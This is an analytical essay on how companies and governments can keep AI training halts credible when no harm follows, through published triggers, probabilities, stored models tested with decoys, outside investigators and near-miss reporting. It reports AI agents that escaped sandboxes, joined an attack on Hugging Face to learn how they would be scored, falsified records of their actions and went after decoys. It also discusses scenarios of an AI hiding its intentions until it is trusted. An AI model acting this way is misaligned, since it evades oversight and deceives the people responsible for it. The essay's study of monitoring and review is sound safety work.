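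The prime minister's warning was hardly a false alarm, since the next war after 1918 did devastate Europe. The lists may also include threats that people averted. Mueller quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial which argued that people can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If restraint is part of the reason that the nuclear war Morgenthau warned of never came, then the history of nuclear weapons supports halting dangerous technology. Mueller could reply that the war never came because the two sides settled their political quarrel, but even then the danger could have been real.

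Mueller argues that Morgenthau lost credibility because he had claimed that nothing could be done. Today's alarmists, Mueller says, are "more cagey" and give a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade. If humanity survives, they can claim to have been 90% right.

A forecast of a 10% risk per decade should lose little credibility when nothing happens. If someone thinks a 10% risk and zero risk are equally likely, her confidence in the 10% forecast should fall from 50% to about 47% after one quiet decade, and to about 37% after five. Mueller is right that such a forecast is very hard to discredit. For the same reason, the fact that a quiet decade hasn't discredited it does little to support it.

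Forecasts that give dates are easier to hold against the people who made them. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, criticizes "AI 2027", an April 2025 scenario in which an AI system exterminates humanity. Writing in late November 2026, he points out that 2027, its stated most likely year, is about six weeks away. But the extermination in the scenario happens in mid-2030, so its absence in 2027 would not refute the scenario.

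The halts also make the forecasts harder to test. Like Ferguson's forecast of half a million deaths, a forecast of what AI companies will build if nobody stops them isn't proved wrong just because somebody did. But a halt can excuse only about as much delay as it caused. A forecaster can reasonably blame a two-week pause for being two weeks out, and perhaps a few months out if the pause disrupted other work. The pauses of August 2026 won't explain why a forecast still hasn't come true by 2035.

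Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian account of a *New York Times* essay, describes how people come to hear warnings as predictions. A campaigner draws a rising line and calls it the possible fate of humanity. Even if she only wants to prevent that fate, she sounds like a prophet, and people will judge her by whether it happens.

Mueller's remark about Morgenthau is plausible, but he offers no survey showing that the public ever trusted Morgenthau less. Loeb mentions polls in which many people doubt that we will meet the challenges of AI, which is different from doubting the people who warn about them. The cry-wolf studies concern storms and electric shocks, so we can't use them to estimate how much trust an AI company loses after a halt. Measuring that loss would take the same kind of before-and-after survey as for Y2K.

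### A date fault or an army?

The comparison with Y2K is popular, but people draw different lessons from it. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, grants that the bug was real but says that fear created a spending frenzy, and he accuses companies of profiting from anxiety about AI in the same way. Smith (2026), in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, sums up his message as "The nation needs to modernize, but safely", which is close to what sensible people were saying about old computers in 1998. Loeb sees Y2K as a challenge that people met and then laughed about. All three views have some support in what happened.

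The comparison with Y2K fails in more important ways. Bryan (2026), in *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, notes that Y2K had a deadline and a known repair, and that nobody wanted the bug, whereas millions of people are deliberately making AI more powerful. Blessing, who prepared the BBC's systems in the Americas for the year 2000, recalls in *Every Day is Y2K* that the job was over by the morning of January 1. He says models like Mythos have exposed thousands of unknown security flaws within weeks and later models will find more, so he expects no similar end to the work.

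A programmer who repaired a Y2K date fault in 1998 could also count on the repair lasting, because the fault would not change. A sandbox that contains this year's AI agents may not contain next year's, which may be more capable. AI also has no deadline like midnight on 31 December 1999, so nobody can say how long a period without incidents must last before it counts as a result.

Egypt in 1973 was a different kind of danger, an opponent who could see that conditions were bad and wait for better ones. Human attackers can do the same. If one company withholds a model that is good at hacking, criminals can wait for its release or look for a similar one elsewhere. Rival developers can undermine the halt without meaning any harm, because if they build what the first company declined to build, their model does the damage instead.

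An AI system might in theory wait as well. In the "AI 2027" scenario, as Pinker describes it, the system waits until people believe they have made it safe. If such a system existed, its good behaviour during a halt would not be reassuring. But good behaviour isn't evidence that a system is waiting. The agents of July and September 2026 did not wait. They went through gaps in their enclosures and left traces that people could later find. For now, their behaviour looks more like a fault that returns in a new form with each model than a planned attack held back for the right moment.

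A company can use a halt to repair a fault and then carry on, though it will have to check again with the next model. But if the danger is an opponent who can wait, a halt that ends on a fixed date may only postpone the attack. Israel ended its Blue-White alert in August 1973, and Egypt attacked in October.

A halt that only postpones an accident could damage the case for later halts even more than one that prevents it. Critics can say the halt was unnecessary if nothing goes wrong after training resumes, and that it didn't help if something does. Both criticisms could be unfair, because a two-month delay is valuable if hospitals and power companies use it to repair their systems.

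On 2 December 2026, the American government urged technology, finance, energy and health care companies, among others, to strengthen their systems before criminals and hostile states had widespread use of advanced AI, according to The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026). The same statement said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". If the companies do the work and the attacks fail, people could easily quote that sentence as proof that the work was unnecessary.

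## How could a halt stay credible when no harm follows?

A halt is most likely to stay credible if the people who order it say beforehand what would justify it, and afterwards keep enough evidence for outsiders to check. Even then, nobody will be able to tell whether some halts were needed, and others will turn out to have been false alarms.

### Triggers stated in advance

An AI company can publish in advance the test results that would make it stop. People can then judge the halt by whether those results occurred, which protects the decision from outcome bias. Similarly, a homeowner could agree, before an electrician opens the wall, to pay for new wiring if the old insulation fails a particular test. After ten years without a fire, she could not accuse him of inventing the standard to justify his bill.

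OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it must also reduce the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can do either of two things without human help: find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

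On 7 August OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra might meet this threshold. In further tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, so by 1 September the company had concluded that it did meet the threshold. The August warning was right about what Astra could do, at least by OpenAI's own tests. Those tests don't show that the pause averted an attack, because a model that can break into a system may never do so.

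The wording also gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. The company decides how many systems count as "many" and when a risk is sufficiently reduced, and in August it said it would revise the framework. Revisions may be sensible, but a company that changes a threshold after seeing a test result loses the benefit of having set it in advance. OpenAI should at least keep the old wording public and say which version applied to each halt.

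OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more precise trigger. When automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Such a rule will stop a lot of harmless work. Suppose it causes 50 pauses a year at $100,000 each, and only five of them interrupt a real break-in. Nine in ten pauses are then false alarms, but the rule still saves more than the $5 million it costs if the average break-in would have cost more than $1 million. A company that publishes the share of false alarms it expects will have less to explain when one occurs.

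Rival companies could also agree on triggers. On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The company argued for common standards partly because its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Its suggested measures included perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. People who already suspect the company of exaggerating have little reason to accept a trigger that only the company can check.

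InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its new models by six weeks, and that Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incident. Such a halt needs a published trigger even more than one that follows a break-in, because outsiders have no event to judge it by.

A company can also make stopping routine. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. An airline can ground a plane after a failed inspection without predicting a crash, so the decision doesn't look mistaken when other planes land safely. If every model passes, though, outsiders can't tell whether the models are safe or the review is a formality.

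### Giving the odds

A company that announces "this model will break out" will look foolish if nothing happens. If it instead gives a 20% chance of a breakout, people should expect nothing to happen most of the time.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether stating the odds helps. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), 354 people took part. For each of a series of imaginary nights, they saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, then decided whether to salt a town's roads. They received a large penalty if they left the roads unsalted on a freezing night. The researchers varied how often the computer recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing.

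False alarms made people moderately less willing to follow the advice, and slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decisions. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) found a similar pattern when people used snow forecasts to decide whether to close schools. People trusted inaccurate forecasts less, but they lost less trust when the forecasts included probabilities.

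These results are encouraging, but participants could learn whether the night had been freezing even if they had salted the roads, because salt doesn't change the temperature. A company that stops a model doesn't learn what the model would have done. The experiments therefore show that probabilities help people tolerate false alarms they can recognise, but not how people respond when nobody can tell whether the alarm was false.

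Forecasters can also use probabilities as an excuse, which was Mueller's complaint about those who give extinction a 10% chance. The remedy is to track how often the forecasts turn out to be right. If a company gives a 20% chance of real danger in each of 50 pauses, about ten of those pauses should turn out to have involved real danger. If reviewers can find only two, the company has been exaggerating. But reviewers need a way to judge each case, which requires a substitute for the thermometer.

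### Keeping the model and testing it

When no harm follows a halt, the best substitute for seeing that harm is to test a copy of the stopped model in a sealed environment, with decoys in place of real targets. OpenAI built such a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the July break-in. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests when it ran without the public product's safeguards, while Astra never did.

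The result depends heavily on the setting. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. A drop of that size would reduce 56% to about 0.5%. A company could therefore make its halt look essential or pointless by choosing the setting, so a reviewer should insist on results from the conditions of the work the company stopped.

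Recordings of past incidents are useful too. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI tested its new monitoring in a simulation of the July incident. The company said the monitoring could have alerted it about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But engineers had improved the monitoring after the incident, so they knew what it had to catch. The September incident was a fairer test because it was new. OpenAI said its monitoring flagged that incident within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October.

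Evidence can also become unavailable. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the hacking, and barred even its own researchers from using it. This was a cautious way to store a dangerous model, but nobody can test it while these restrictions remain. Some agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and a few had succeeded on a small scale. Companies therefore need to keep copies of such records where the system under test can't reach them.

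A company could also tamper with the records. Others could detect this if the company published a digital fingerprint of the stored files on the day of the halt. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the files, and it would no longer match if anybody changed them. It would not prove that the files were complete.

### Letting outsiders examine the evidence

At the end of July, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident at its offices. Two came from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days there over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn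 how an automated scorer would mark their work.

The reviewers found that the agents had recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway, which counts against one sceptic's claim that the models did "exactly what they were told to do". But the reviewers also found that many agents had been given tasks they did not know were impossible, which drove them to look for ways to cheat. This supports the sceptics who blamed a badly designed test.

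OpenAI first gave the outside reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. A reviewer who sees only these can't tell how many agents behaved well. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. Most of these still came from agents that had used the message board, though OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

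OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The reviewers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs, or ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Their report is therefore good evidence of what went wrong in July, but it can't show whether the pauses in August prevented anything.

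The reviewers also had far too much to read, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5% of the attacking agents had been copies of that model. The reviewers noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

Readers could easily overestimate how many people checked the incident. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) mentions reports by two independent firms, but Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the same report as METR's and counts only once. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is a separate account that drew on the outside investigators' work, but those investigators had not seen it before publication and did not verify its claims.

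The reviewers depended on the company, too. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the investigation. METR also admits it worried that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and says this affected judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for the admission, which shows how hard it is to criticise a company whose cooperation you will need again.

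A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents. That would solve much of the problem with company halts. But if a government ordered the halt, investigators it chose might be reluctant to call the halt a mistake, so someone else should choose them.

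### Stopping less

A false alarm damages trust less when the halt cost little. If a company can get the same protection by stopping only the risky part of its work, at a twentieth of the cost of stopping everything, the probability of harm needed to justify the halt is also a twentieth as high.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small halt of this kind. A few employees were using a model that could work on one problem for a long time, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI stopped their access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. Reviewers could run the new tests on both the old and new versions of the model.

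After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each project separately before deciding whether to resume it. This let useful projects restart early, though the company still reported "great cost and delays". Monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

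A narrow halt can fail if it leaves the source of the danger running. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and left out some tests and training that used tools. The July break-in happened during a test. If nobody knows where the fault lies, a company may have to stop more work than it would like and narrow the halt as it learns more.

### Recording near misses

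In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the country had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

In 1976 the American aviation authority and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect such cases. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

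A similar system for AI would record dangers before anyone had to defend a halt. If 30 reports from several companies described the same weakness in a sandbox, a later pause to repair it would be much easier to justify. The reports should include how close each incident came to causing harm, since Dillon found that people took more care when they knew this.

Such a system would not show how common the danger was. Reporting is voluntary, so reports may rise because people are making more mistakes or because they are more willing to admit them. Anonymity would also be harder to provide than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly the same kind of plane. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a reader could often guess which one had sent a report. Records also don't help if nobody acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports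 that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the July attack, including an alert on 27 June.

### Judging a halt after six quiet months

Suppose a company plans to train a model on 10,000 long tasks with access to tools. It first tests the model on 200 tasks in a sealed environment, and announces that it will halt if the model tries to leave its permitted area in five or more. A model that tried this in 1% of tasks would reach five in about one set of tests in twenty. This model tries it in nine. The company stops the planned training, says there was a 30% chance that the training would have led to a break-in elsewhere, and spends six weeks strengthening its sandbox. Six months later, nothing bad has happened.

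To judge the halt, a reviewer would need:

- the trigger, as the company published it before the test;
- the model as it was on the day of the test, with the test's settings and scoring rules;
- the records of all 200 tasks, including the 191 in which the model behaved;
- the plans for the training, including what the model could have reached and how the company would have monitored it;
- internal messages about the schedule.

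The reviewer rebuilds the planned environment with decoys in place of outside systems and runs the stored model 500 times. Suppose the model reaches a decoy in ten runs, and the monitoring the company had at the time stops six of them. The other four are 0.8% of the runs, or 80 break-ins in 10,000 tasks if nobody intervened. Even if real systems were ten times harder to enter than the decoys, the company should have expected eight break-ins. The reviewer can reasonably conclude that the halt averted a break-in, unless the messages show that the company would have postponed the training anyway because of a chip shortage.

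The reviewer might instead find a scoring error. Perhaps the model opened a help page that the instructions allowed, and the scoring program counted this as an escape eight times. The true count would then be one, well below the trigger, and the company would have halted by mistake.

Showing that the training was safe would be harder. Suppose the model reaches no decoys in 500 runs. A model that broke out 0.6% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of reaching none, and would break out about 60 times in 10,000 tasks. To rule out with the same confidence any rate above 0.01%, or one expected break-out over the whole training, the reviewer would need about 30,000 clean runs, three times the number of tasks the company had planned. The reviewer can therefore be sure that the trigger was mistaken but less sure that there was no danger.

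The reviewer may have to call the case undecidable if the company has deleted the model, if nobody wrote down what the planned training would have allowed it to reach, or if the model behaves differently whenever it can tell it is being tested. An undecidable case should not count as a success. If a company loses evidence it promised to keep, people have good reason to trust its next warning less.

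### What may stay secret?

Details of an escape could help criminals, but the public doesn't need them to understand that a model reached decoys in ten runs out of 500. The people who can repair a flaw do need to know about it, and OpenAI says it was telling the software's maintainers about two unknown flaws that Astra had discovered. Once the maintainers have repaired such flaws and users have installed the repairs, the company can publish more. This won't work for every danger, because a software update can't protect people from a biological weapon if its recipe is published. In such cases, a few trusted reviewers would have to examine the evidence for the public.

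Companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons. OpenAI limited how many passages of the agents' reasoning METR could quote directly, and METR says this was to protect intellectual property. A report should give the reason for each important omission, so that readers don't mistake a trade secret for information withheld for safety.

### Admitting a false alarm

A company could keep every record and still explain away every result. If the stored model behaves well, the company could say the model was hiding its intentions, and if a rival's model does no harm, it could say the rival was lucky. The company could defend any halt this way, even a foolish one, because no outcome would count as evidence against the decision.

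The company or government that orders a halt should say at the start what would make it admit a false alarm. It should admit one if the trigger rested on an error and no other evidence of danger remains, or if testers run the model under the planned conditions, enough times to detect the feared behaviour, and it never appears. The possibility that the model was hiding its intentions should delay the admission only if there is evidence for it, such as reasoning in which the model discusses how to deceive its testers.

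A company can admit a false alarm without admitting a bad decision. If the company could have found the scoring error by reading nine transcripts in an afternoon, halting without reading them was careless. But if engineers needed three weeks to find the error, the halt was reasonable on the evidence they had.

An authority that gives honest probabilities will regularly have to admit to false alarms. If it orders ten halts and estimates a 30% chance of real danger each time, it should expect about seven false alarms. If the cases are independent, the chance that all ten dangers were real is about six in a million, so a claim to have averted ten disasters would not be credible.
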